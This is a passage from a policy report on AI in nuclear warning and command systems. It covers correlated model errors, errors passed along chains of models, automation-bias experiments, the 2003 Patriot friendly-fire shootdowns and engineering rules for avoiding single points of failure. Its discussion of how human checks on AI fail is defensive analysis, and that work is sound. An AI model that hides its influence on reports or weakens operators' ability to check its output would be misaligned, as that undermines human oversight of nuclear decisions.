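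A mistaken belief about the enemy could spread in the same way. If the simulator always showed an attack as a massive salvo, both models might dismiss a small one. If it never showed a large but harmless set of test launches, both might mistake one for an attack. A second simulator would help only if its designers relied on different intelligence estimates. A shared test can also make the purchased models more alike, because officials who always buy the top scorers will tend to get models with the same strengths and untested weaknesses.

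### How much of this applies to missile warning

Most of the measurements above come from language models answering test questions. A missile-warning classifier is a narrow program that uses physical data such as brightness, speed and altitude. It does not need to learn from web pages, so it would not pick up errors that spread through shared text. The test questions also often include tempting wrong answers, and the models get many of them wrong, while a warning system is useful only if its errors are rare. The percentages above are therefore not estimates for missile warning. Errors there could be less correlated because the models are more specialised, or more correlated because there are fewer sources of data.

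Cao and colleagues' work on cars is a closer comparison, because a camera and a LiDAR respond to different physical signals, as a satellite and a radar do. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same street scenes, containing 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 53.6 per cent of the objects and the LiDAR detector missed 39.8 per cent. Both detectors missed the same 31.2 per cent of objects, compared with the 21.3 per cent expected if their misses had been independent.

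Distant objects were hard for both detectors, which explains part of the difference. But even among objects less than 10 metres away, both detectors missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their misses had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this pattern for software, where some inputs are difficult for everyone. The result is evidence that using different physics does not by itself make two automated channels independent.

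The second sensor was still very useful. The LiDAR detector found 22.4 per cent of all the objects after the camera detector had missed them, and the camera detector found another 8.6 per cent that the LiDAR detector had missed. Cao and colleagues counted only missed objects, so their figures don't measure how often two sensors would raise the same false alarm. No comparable measurement for infrared satellites and warning radars is public.

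### When one model's output feeds another

Errors can also pass from one AI model to another. Shanahan warns that if several models are embedded in connected systems, a seemingly minor error in one could have disproportionate effects elsewhere. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which each stage's results feed the next. They see an opportunity for AI to improve several stages at once, but a mistake could also pass from one stage to the next.

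Suppose one model translates intercepted messages and mistranslates a routine exercise order as an order to prepare to fire. A second model summarises the day's intelligence and reports that enemy forces are preparing to fire. A third, which scores missile warnings, uses that summary as background and so needs less evidence from the sensors to report an attack. A fourth drafts options for the President. If each model is right 98 per cent of the time and nothing later in the chain corrects a mistake, the chain is right only about 92 per cent of the time.

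Information about uncertainty can also be lost between models. The translation model might have assigned its reading only 60 per cent confidence, but if it passes on just the sentence, the next model receives no indication that the reading is doubtful. The chain becomes more dangerous if it forms a loop. If the summary goes into a database that the translation model consults for context, the model will be more likely to read the next ambiguous message as an order to fire. An officer who tried to verify the claim might then find several supporting reports that all came from one mistranslation.

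Errors can also spread through chains of ordinary software, as they did when a NORAD chip failed in 1980. NORAD could guard against a repeat with software that compared each outgoing message with the data used to produce it. Such a check is much harder when a model has turned the data into a judgement, because the same data may support more than one reasonable summary.

Testing each model separately would not reveal all these interactions. Shanahan argues that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames essential but insufficient. Testers might also leave out some of the models. In the example above, the mistake began with a translation model, but only the model that scores missile warnings would obviously belong on a list of nuclear warning software.

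## Whether the human operator is an independent check

If a human operator has nothing to go on except the output of an AI warning system, the system is still a single point of failure. Officials usually answer worries about AI in nuclear warning by promising to keep a human in the loop. General Cotton of STRATCOM made that promise to Congress in 2025, and several governments have made similar pledges. Keeping the decision with a person doesn't ensure that the person could tell if the system was wrong.

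### What independence requires

A human operator is an independent check only if they have information that the machine did not process, time to use it, the competence to judge it, and the authority to disagree. The table applies these four conditions to the American system as public sources describe it.

| Condition | Warning officer | Senior officers in a conference | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
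| Separate information | Can phone the sensor crews, which helps if they still have their own readings | Can question several command posts, but all may have the same processed picture | Mostly a spoken briefing, plus knowledge of the political situation |
| Time | A few minutes | A few minutes, partly taken up by explaining the situation | Perhaps ten minutes, and less if the missile comes from a nearby submarine |
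| Competence | Trained on the equipment, but has never seen a real attack | Experienced in command, but probably less familiar with the software | Seldom a specialist in sensors or software |
| Authority to disagree | Can report doubts to superiors | NORAD's commander can declare that he has no confidence in a warning | Complete |

People higher in the chain of command have more authority but less access to the original evidence. This did little harm during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers at several command posts had direct data from some of the sensors. If an AI model combined the sensor data before it reached the staff, there would still be a human at every stage, but none of them could check the sensors independently.

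People would still have their knowledge of politics. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the context to judge whether it is a threat. Petrov relied partly on this kind of knowledge when he dismissed the Soviet satellite warning in 1983. But the software the Pentagon asked for in September 2026 would combine intelligence reports with sensor data, so it would also process some of the context, leaving the operator with less separate information to check it against.

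Faster software can also leave people less time for checking. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams asks what human control means if AI shortens the timeline so much that people must rely on it to keep up. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that speed may weaken oversight of war plans as well as decisions. A president chooses among options that staff prepared earlier, so a mistake in the plans could go unnoticed even if the president had plenty of time to decide.

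### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback and then did ten timed rounds. They had 10 seconds and a partly obscured picture in the easier rounds, and 7 seconds with one feature completely hidden in the harder ones.

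After most answers, participants received advice said to come from an AI program or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice was attributed to AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge can make people more willing to rely on AI. However, these rates measure reliance rather than error, because they include changes that corrected a mistake.

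People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change an answer on AI advice in the harder rounds. But they had both less time and less to see in those rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time pressure alone.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When that advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI background.

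Kahn and colleagues describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They think training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the civilians. They also scored much higher in practice, at 77 per cent against the civilians' 52 per cent, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. The adjustment included practice scores, but it may not have removed every effect of such a large gap.

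The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but their trust depended on a claim they could not check. An exaggerated claim about a warning system could mislead every officer who heard it.

In the earlier Bayesian example, one alarm meant about a 1 per cent chance of attack, and a second alarm from an independent sensor raised the chance to 91 per cent. If an officer reviewed the first alarm instead, and approved 95 per cent of true warnings and 8.3 per cent of false ones, the officer's approval would raise the chance only to about 10 per cent. If the officer approved false warnings at the civilians' rate of 18.2 per cent, the chance would be about 5 per cent. An officer who approved everything would leave it at 1 per cent. A careful reviewer can screen out false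 alarms, but the reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence of an attack than an alarm from a second sensor.

Warning officers might do worse than the cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a warning officer may see the system's conclusion first. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, while any system a military put into service would nearly always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate could therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining errors.

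### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, can fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after misidentifying it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the shootdown had no single cause. The Tornado carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that this equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working. The UK Ministry of Defence also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, the crew's training and the battery's autonomous operation.

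*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. This is worrying for anyone who relies on human oversight, because the crew did what the Army expected of them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with poor links to other radars. The crew therefore had little separate information with which to correct the software.

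After the Tornado was lost, commanders added a human check. They put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who led a study of Patriot's operators after the war, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this check failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. The officer had the authority to prevent the launch, but did not know or did not remember that his order would cause one.

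Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces both losses to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. It consisted largely of rote drills, and the Patriot community encouraged crews to trust the system without question. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that some of the officers' skills had atrophied during 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also doubts that training is a complete solution, because people are bad at staying alert for rare failures.

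Patriot's record could easily have made crews too confident. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 of them. Yet friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of its targets, because real attacks were rare, as they are in nuclear warning.

The automation also saved lives. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and that none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to control every step of an interception. Nuclear warning allows somewhat more time, and a warning officer's mistake does not automatically fire a weapon. The Patriot cases are therefore better evidence of how crews lose the ability to check a machine than of how likely a mistaken nuclear launch is.

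Missile-warning officers could lose their skills in a similar way. In 1979 and early 1980, they evaluated a possible threat to North America about once every four days. If AI filtered out nine in ten of these, one would remain about every five weeks. If five crews shared the work, each would handle one roughly every six months. The remaining cases would probably be harder than those the software had removed.

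### When people stop trusting the system

After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could often arrive before permission was given. The restriction did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came. It applied to every Patriot unit, including those that had made no mistakes, so a loss of trust can also act as a common-mode failure.

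People can also reject correct information from a machine. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. More trust in the computer would have prevented the disaster.

Officers can reasonably doubt a lone missile alarm, since it is almost certainly false. Their distrust becomes a failure when they doubt every warning equally, including one that two independent sensors support. Suppose a warning system misses 1 per cent of attacks, and officers tired of false alarms dismiss one true warning in ten. The chance of missing an attack then rises to about 11 per cent with the same equipment.

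The experiments provide limited evidence about distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues classified about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups as rejections of correct AI advice. But they counted 1,592 rounds for the civilians, about the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. The rates at which people followed wrong advice may also be too low, because anyone whose first answer was already wrong had nothing to change.

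### People make mistakes too

A human check may be independent but still unreliable. In 1962, the radar operators in New Jersey mistook a test tape and a satellite for an attack, with no AI involved. According to the Defense Science Board, the crew of a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery during the 2003 Iraq war because they thought it was an enemy missile system. Shanahan, who wants people to keep the decision to launch, accepts that people will always be highly fallible.

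People also share causes of failure. Two of the serious alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in the middle of the night. In a similar case today, the people in an emergency conference might all be tired and frightened. They would have heard the same briefing, and junior officers might hesitate to contradict a general. Five people who agree under these conditions are not five independent channels. Software does not get tired or defer to rank, so there is good reason to use it alongside people, provided that they don't both depend on the same faulty data.

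A good decision aid could also help people notice their own mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly during practice and then changed their answers on AI advice. About half of the changes corrected a mistake among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. The advice was no better than chance, yet some participants could still tell when to take it. A reliable aid would presumably help them more, but the experiment was not designed to measure this.

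### Influence that leaders cannot see

People can allow for an AI system's weaknesses only if they know it was used, and leaders might not know, as in the earlier Maven example. Shanahan adds that US government agencies are trying out generative AI for many tasks, so an analysis written for an ordinary purpose may later feed into nuclear planning with no mention of how it was produced. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret large amounts of data. The statement makes unnoticed influence more plausible, but it does not show that AI shapes warnings of attack or advice to a president.

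Suppose a missile warning arrives and the President already thinks the odds of an attack are 1 to 10. Two intelligence reports describe enemy forces preparing for war, and each seems strong enough to triple the odds. If the reports are independent, the chance of an attack is about 47 per cent. But if two analysts used the same model to summarise the same intercepted messages, the second report adds nothing and the chance is about 23 per cent. The President would see two reports from two offices and could not know to discount one.

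Intelligence analysts repeated each other's mistakes before AI, but a widely used model could make this problem worse by introducing the same mistake in many offices at once. Shanahan wants officials to study how AI influences intelligence before a crisis, because there may be no time to do so during one. The disclosure rule he recommends would also help, but if analysts come to use AI for most of their work, nearly every report will carry the same label. Leaders would also need to know which reports relied on the same model and data.

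### One person's authority

The American President can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, and is therefore a single point of failure for the "never" half of the always/never requirement. This is dangerous if the President believes a false warning or acts irrationally. The military does not trust a single missile officer in this way, and requires at least two to act together to launch.

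The main argument for sole authority is that it protects the "always" half. A submarine-launched missile might leave only minutes for a decision, and if two people had to agree, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off either one. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable, the order would fail almost 10 per cent of the time. Under sole authority, succession rules allow someone else to take over if the President dies. Supporters also argue that giving the power to one elected civilian keeps it out of military hands and avoids confusion over whose order is valid.

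The argument from speed is strongest when missiles are already on their way. It is much weaker when a president is considering using nuclear weapons first, because there will often be time to consult, and some critics would require a second official's consent in that case. This requirement would guard against a president acting irrationally, but it would be a much weaker safeguard against a false warning if both officials had heard the same briefing, because the same mistake could convince them both.

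## Engineering principles for avoiding single points of failure

Engineers who design nuclear power stations and airliners have worked for decades to keep one fault from defeating several safeguards at once. Their rules are mostly public, unlike those for NC3. Analysts of AI in NC3 have proposed many of the same principles, usually in less detail.

### How reactors and airliners guard against shared faults

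American rules for reactors begin with the *single-failure criterion*, which requires a safety system to still do its job after any one component fails, along with anything else that the failure disables. Designers usually meet this requirement with duplicate channels, which do not protect against a design mistake that every channel shares. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs systematically for failures of this kind.

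The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how its staff should review digital controls for hidden design faults, including software faults. Under the four-point policy behind it, an applicant must assess whether the plant has enough layers of defence, and enough variety among them, to cope with such a fault. The applicant must then analyse how each possible shared fault would affect the plant, and show that the design prevents the fault or limits its effects, or that the fault adds little risk. Otherwise, the plant needs another means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to disable. Finally, the control room must have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the digital system, unless the applicant can show that another arrangement is equally safe.

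Applicants can assume that a hidden design fault has happened and work out the consequences, so they do not have to estimate its likelihood, which traditional methods cannot predict. In one version of the analysis, they set the probability of the shared failure to 1 and calculate how much more often the reactor core would suffer damage. An increase of less than one in a million per year passes that part of the test. This avoids the main weakness of the beta-factor model, the lack of a reliable β for software.

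The guidance requires each of the diverse parts to be able to do the whole job alone. They cannot share a power supply, memory, data bus or communications module whose failure could stop them all, or a maintenance tool that could damage them all. A government that bought two AI warning models from different companies would meet very few of these requirements by doing so.

The guidance also requires that if a minor system connects to an important one, reviewers must assess the combination as strictly as the important one. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, classes AI for diagnostics and predictive maintenance as a low-risk use in NC3. By the reactor standard, that would be true only if the software could not affect a more important system. A diagnostic program that could change settings on both the satellite ground stations and the radars would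 need the strictest review.

Airliners cannot shut down in flight, so their controls have to keep working. The Airbus A320 has two main kinds of flight-control computer, with different processors from different manufacturers, and either kind can control the aircraft. If all the computers fail, the pilots still have mechanical control of the rudder and the tailplane trim. Each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers contains three different makes of processor.

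These designs protect well against a faulty chip, but the computers still share specifications and sensor readings. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent brief false readings, and the flight computers twice pushed the aircraft's nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that the computers' method for filtering out bad readings could not handle that pattern.

NC3 designers could adopt the civil rules on shared tools and connections, and the practice of assuming a shared fault and tracing its effects. Other parts of civil practice are harder to transfer. A reactor has a safe state, but a missile warning system has no output that is safe whether or not an attack is under way. Airlines make millions of flights a year and learn from published accident reports, while warning crews have never seen a real attack. The reactor guidance also addresses accidental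 design faults, but an enemy can choose when and where a failure happens.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes borrowing another civil practice by setting a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. Analysts would assess each combination of AI and other components against that limit. Experience could never show that a system met a strict limit, because it would take about three million years without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in a million per year. Analysts would instead need a model that included a guess about how leaders respond to false warnings. Comparing two designs is easier, because the same guess applies to both and mostly cancels out.

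### Separate channels and real diversity

Two sensors provide independent evidence only if their reports stay separate until they reach the person who compares them, so each sensor needs its own processing, data link and display. The reactor guidance applies a similar idea to manual controls, which should connect downstream of any equipment the shared fault could affect. In missile warning, the equivalent is a line from the sensor site to the command post that bypasses the fusion computer.

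Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI fusing all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. That is probably true if the AI had used the same data as NORAD's displays, but data directly from the sensors could have exposed the error, as it did for the officers.

If sensor reports are kept separate, staff may miss the whole picture, as Mishra and Reiner say happened before NORAD introduced Pathfinder. A command post could display the fused assessment beside the separate reports, which would keep the benefits of both. But under time pressure, staff might look only at the fused assessment.

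Redundant systems should differ in their data, type of model, hardware and supplier. The tests of AI models described earlier suggest that using different training data and different kinds of model reduces shared errors more reliably than using different suppliers. A designer might use machine learning for the infrared data and rule-based software for the radar data, run them on different processors, and test them with separately built simulators.

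Diversity requires the owner to pay for two sets of specialists, spare parts and tests. No accepted measure shows how much diversity is enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mentions one method of scoring it, but warns reviewers not to rely on the score alone because nobody has benchmarked the method.

### Working without the AI

Lin gives six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

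- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies are already doing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Testers can compare the output with a known right answer.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Something independent of the AI can prevent the worst consequences of a failure.

A model that judged missile warnings would do badly on the first four of the six measures. Engineers can do little about these four, though a longer decision time would help with review. Engineers have much more control over the last two. Lin advises against combining the six into one score, since they measure different things.

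If a system is to keep working when its AI is switched off, the staff must still receive the raw sensor data and have ordinary software to process them and displays that do not depend on the model. They must also stay in practice at working without the AI. This means paying for two ways of doing the same job, so a government that adopts AI to save money or staff will be tempted to drop the older one.

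It may also become hard to tell which path is free of AI. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may enter core NC3 systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. A backup without an AI warning model might still use a network manager or security program that contains AI. Its maintainers would have to check for AI again after every major upgrade.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems limits how far a fault or an intruder can spread. Participants at the Federation's 2025 workshop proposed air-gapping, or leaving computers without any network connection, so that AI agents could not spread between systems. The workshop report also recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts, such as launch authority. Where some connection is necessary, the reactor guidance accepts a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction. It could send nuclear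 warning data to a missile defence network and let nothing back.

Strictly separating the two systems would remove the extra routes for orders that a joint network offers, and the separation is incomplete as long as both use the same satellites.

### Failing visibly

Hays wants NC3 design to prioritize resilience over speed and to provide *graceful degradation*, meaning that the failure of one component reduces what the system can do without causing the rest to fail. If a fusion model fails, for example, staff should still receive each sensor's own report. If a radar fails, the model should reduce its confidence by a known amount and show that it is using only infrared data.

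The reactor guidance mentions a *watchdog timer*, a simple device that acts if a computer stops sending a regular signal. In a reactor, it can move the equipment to a safe state. In a warning centre, it should mark the channel as unavailable, because staff could think a blank screen means that nothing is approaching or that an attack has disabled a radar. The bomb alarms of the 1960s used a yellow light for this purpose.

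A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of an emergency cooling system that starts only partly while control room indicators show success. Operators may take longer to correct this than if nothing had started. Similarly, a warning model might lose its radar data but still report confirmation from two sensors. Designers therefore must decide in advance how the system should behave after each important loss. An enemy who learns these rules might deliberately cause a small failure to push the system into a weaker mode.

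Staff also need to see where each AI contribution came from. A useful display would show which sensors and software version produced the assessment, how old the data are, and how strongly each sensor supports the assessment. This helps staff notice when two reports come from the same model. Hays recommends software whose reasoning commanders can follow step by step, but acknowledges that this becomes harder as AI becomes more capable. Lin is more sceptical and argues that machine learning by itself can give statistical explanations but not causal ones. If he is right, the sensor readings will often be more useful than the model's account of its reasoning. Staff have only minutes, however, and each extra item on the display takes some of their attention.

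### Simple software and slow updates

Under the reactor guidance, testing alone can rule out a shared software fault only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with 40 on/off inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations. A computer that checked a million a second would finish in about 13 days, not counting sequences. An image-recognition model can't be tested this way because it has too many possible inputs. For infrared images 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images is over 24,000 digits long.

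Simple software is valuable wherever it can do the job. A rule that compares an outgoing message with the data behind it is easy to test, and it would have caught the false warnings of June 1980. Some tasks, such as recognising a faint missile against cloud, may be too difficult for simple rules. For these, a designer can use a complex model but limit it to giving advice, and use simpler software to send alerts and check messages.

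Software companies often release an update to a few computers first, watch for problems, and then release it to the rest. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for the kind of update that caused its 2024 outage. In missile warning, engineers could update one channel and leave the other unchanged for several weeks, keeping the old version ready to restore if needed. If one update in 100 has a serious fault and the trial period reveals nine in ten of these faults, the chance that an update damages both channels falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

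A peacetime trial would not reveal a fault that appears only under the volume of data an attack produces. A security fix would also reach the channel updated second late, leaving it exposed until then. If engineers go back to an old version of a learned model, its scores may have a different meaning, so they would also have to restore the old alarm thresholds and tell the staff.

### Finding what the channels share

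A dependency map lists everything each channel needs, including power, cables, clocks, software, suppliers, training data, maintenance tools and staff. Engineers then look for anything that more than one channel needs. They also have to trace the suppliers' suppliers, as Pentagon contractors discovered when they had to find out where they were using Claude.

The American system would be difficult to map, partly because of the gaps in official descriptions that Shanahan pointed out. Hays adds that responsibility for modernising NC3 is divided among too many organisations, and that excessive secrecy between programmes makes AI harder to audit. A complete map would need updating whenever a telephone company rerouted a line, and very few people could be allowed to see it because it would be extremely useful to an enemy.

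A *fault tree* shows how failures combine. An analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as a false warning that both satellite and radar appear to confirm, and works back to its causes. Suppose the satellite channel gives a false alarm because of its own error, s, or a bad software update, u. The radar channel does so because of its own error, r, or the same update. Both give a false alarm if:

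(s or u) and (r or u) = u or (s and r)

The update can cause a false alarm in both channels by itself, so it is a single point of failure. If s and r each have a probability of 0.001 and u has a probability of 0.0001, both channels give a false alarm with a probability of about 0.000101, nearly all of it due to the update. The fault tree gives this result only if the map behind it shows that both channels received the same update. If an analyst didn't realise this and drew the update as two unrelated events, the calculation would give about 0.0000012, which is more than 80 times too low.

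*Fault injection* can reveal connections missing from the map. Engineers deliberately cut a link, freeze a sensor's data or corrupt a message, then see what else stops working. Hays recommends related methods for AI in NC3, including stress tests and exercises in which a team acts as the attacker. Engineers could test each of 200 components alone, but those components form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. They would have to choose which combinations to test, and might choose only those they already suspected of causing problems.

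Testing on the live system is dangerous, as the 1979 false alarm showed, but a separate test system may differ from the live one in a detail that matters. Nuclear-armed states have also not agreed on standards for testing the robustness of algorithms in these systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025).

Exercises with the AI switched off test the staff as well as the equipment. They show how long people take to assess a warning without the model and how often they get it right. They may also reveal that a supposedly separate program fails without the model. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that people who rely on AI would lose their skills and panic if it failed. An annual exercise announced months ahead would be a poor test for these problems, because the staff could practise for it.

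### Improving one warning system

In a hypothetical country, satellites and radars send their data to a single AI model. The model runs on a network that also serves missile defence, and staff see its conclusions on one display system. The supplier updates the main and backup computers at the same time. Staff treat a warning as confirmed only if the system reports that both kinds of sensor support it.

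Suppose, using invented numbers throughout this example, that this system produces 196 false confirmed warnings per million occasions. The fusion model's mistakes cause 100 of them, bad updates 40, bad data from the missile defence network 30, display faults and stray test data 20, solar storms and similar conditions 5, and coincidence 1. The system confirms about 98 per cent of real attacks throughout, and before any warning, the odds of an attack are 1 to 100,000.

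| Change to the system | False warnings removed, per million | False warnings left, per million | Chance that a confirmed warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | None | 196 | 5% |
| A separate model and report for each sensor | 100, but the two models learn from one simulator, which adds 30 | 126 | 7% |
| Rule-based radar software from another supplier, tested on different data | 27 of those 30 | 99 | 9% |
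| Updates to one channel at a time, with the old version kept ready | 38 of 40 | 61 | 14% |
| A one-way link to missile defence | 29 of 30 | 32 | 23% |
| Direct lines from the sensor sites that use no AI or shared display | 19 of 20 | 13 | 43% |
| A visible notice when solar noise or a fault affects a sensor | 3 of 5 | 10 | 49% |

Removing the fusion model eliminated the largest cause of false warnings, but the chance that a confirmed warning was real rose only from 5 to 7 per cent because the other causes remained. Overlooking a single dependency can also keep that chance low. If the engineers had missed one that caused 50 false warnings per million, the final figure would have been 14 per cent instead of 49.

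The ten remaining false warnings come partly from mistaken ideas about what an attack looks like, which the designers of both channels might share. Better engineering has made false confirmed warnings about 20 times rarer, but a president who launched after every confirmed warning would still be wrong about half the time.

The result would look better in a severe crisis. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, a confirmed warning would be real 83 per cent of the time in the original design and 99 per cent in the final one. But those odds would again be a matter of opinion, and a crisis would probably also produce more false warnings.

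### More time to decide

If staff had ten more minutes, they could track the objects for longer, telephone more sensor sites and see whether the first predicted impacts happened. If this let them recognise nine of the ten remaining false warnings, a warning that survived the extra checks would be real about 91 per cent of the time. This change has the largest effect of any in the example, and it also helps with faults that nobody has thought of.

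Officials often present AI as a way to gain time, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that changes in doctrine or organisation, or simpler technology, might also gain time with less risk. It recommends comparing these options before adopting AI, but participants knew of no agreed American method for comparing them.

The most direct way to gain time is to end launch on warning, so that the President never has to act before the warheads arrive. Officials would then recognise most false warnings when no explosions followed. Supporters argue that submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate, so waiting would not leave the country defenceless.

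The main objection to waiting is that the president could lose many of the missiles in silos, and an enemy sure that the president would wait might be more tempted to attack them. A promise to wait is also hard to verify. If the missiles remained ready to launch, the enemy might not believe the promise, and a frightened president might break it.

Lin observes that a country could remove the problem by giving up silo-based missiles, since it would then have no weapons it had to launch quickly to save. He takes no position on whether the United States should. The country would depend more on submarines and bombers, and Lin warns that AI and advanced sensors could make submarines easier to find. With fewer kinds of force, losing one would matter more, just as a warning system with fewer kinds of sensor is more fragile.

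Waiting also places greater demands on communications, because the President or a successor would have to survive the attack and still be able to reach the forces. Hays considers redundancy and resilience the basis of a credible ability to strike back, and argues that stability depends more on assured control and restraint than on speed. A country that wanted to stop relying on launch on warning would therefore have reason to strengthen its command posts and radio links first.

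The safety case for ending launch on warning is strong, because doing so reduces the harm from almost any false warning, whatever the cause. Whether it would make a real attack more likely is a question of deterrence rather than engineering. A government could instead keep the option but plan and train on the assumption that it would wait, which would ease the pressure on a president without removing it.

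### Where the principles conflict

Diversity makes a system more complicated. With two kinds of software, engineers have to maintain two sets of code, and a person or computer has to compare the results. If a computer does the comparing, it can become a new single point of failure, one of the dangers that Sagan saw in redundancy. Having people compare the results avoids this but takes time. A second channel is most useful when it can do the whole job alone and has as few connections to the first as possible.

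Old, isolated equipment eventually becomes impossible to maintain, partly because the people who understand it retire. Participants at the Federation's 2025 workshop noted that much of the American system is still too old to run modern AI, which gives the government time to set requirements before it replaces the equipment. The replacement can remain isolated if designers plan for it, for example by using one-way links to report its condition. If the government waits until the old equipment breaks down, it will probably have to buy whatever is available, with little time to find out what the new equipment shares with the backup.

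Automatic rerouting can keep messages moving after an attack, but Hays lists the risk that it could accidentally bypass key decision-makers, so that authority in effect passes to others. A rule that every message must reach certain people would prevent this, but one unreachable person could then hold up an urgent order. Designers would have to decide which messages can go ahead without reaching all of these people, and show commanders who has been left out.

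## Reviews, laws and international commitments

Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern the final decision to launch. A country could keep such a promise even if one fusion model, from one supplier, produced every warning its leader received. To guard against single points of failure, a law, review or agreement also has to cover what the warning channels share, such as models and suppliers.

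| Measure | Date | Legal force | Status in November 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fail-safe review | Act of December 2021 | Binding on the Pentagon | Findings not public | Weapons, command system and missile warning |
| US act for fiscal 2025 | December 2024 | Statement of policy | In force | Mainly the execution of a president's decision |
| US act for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | Binding on the Pentagon | In force | Military AI in general |
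| US bill for fiscal 2027 | Summer 2026 | None yet | Not passed | Launch decisions, AI incidents |
| US nuclear safety certification | Long-standing | Binding on the armed services | In force | Mainly software that can affect a weapon |
| French, British and American statement | 2022 | Political promise | Not withdrawn | Informing and executing decisions |
| Biden-Xi statement | November 2024 | Political promise | Not withdrawn | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
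| UN General Assembly resolution | December 2025 | Recommendation | Adopted | Whole command systems, in general terms |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference | May 2026 | None | Ended without consensus | Nothing agreed |
| US-China AI dialogue | September 2026 | Political promise | Talks begun | AI incidents, not yet defined |

### American law

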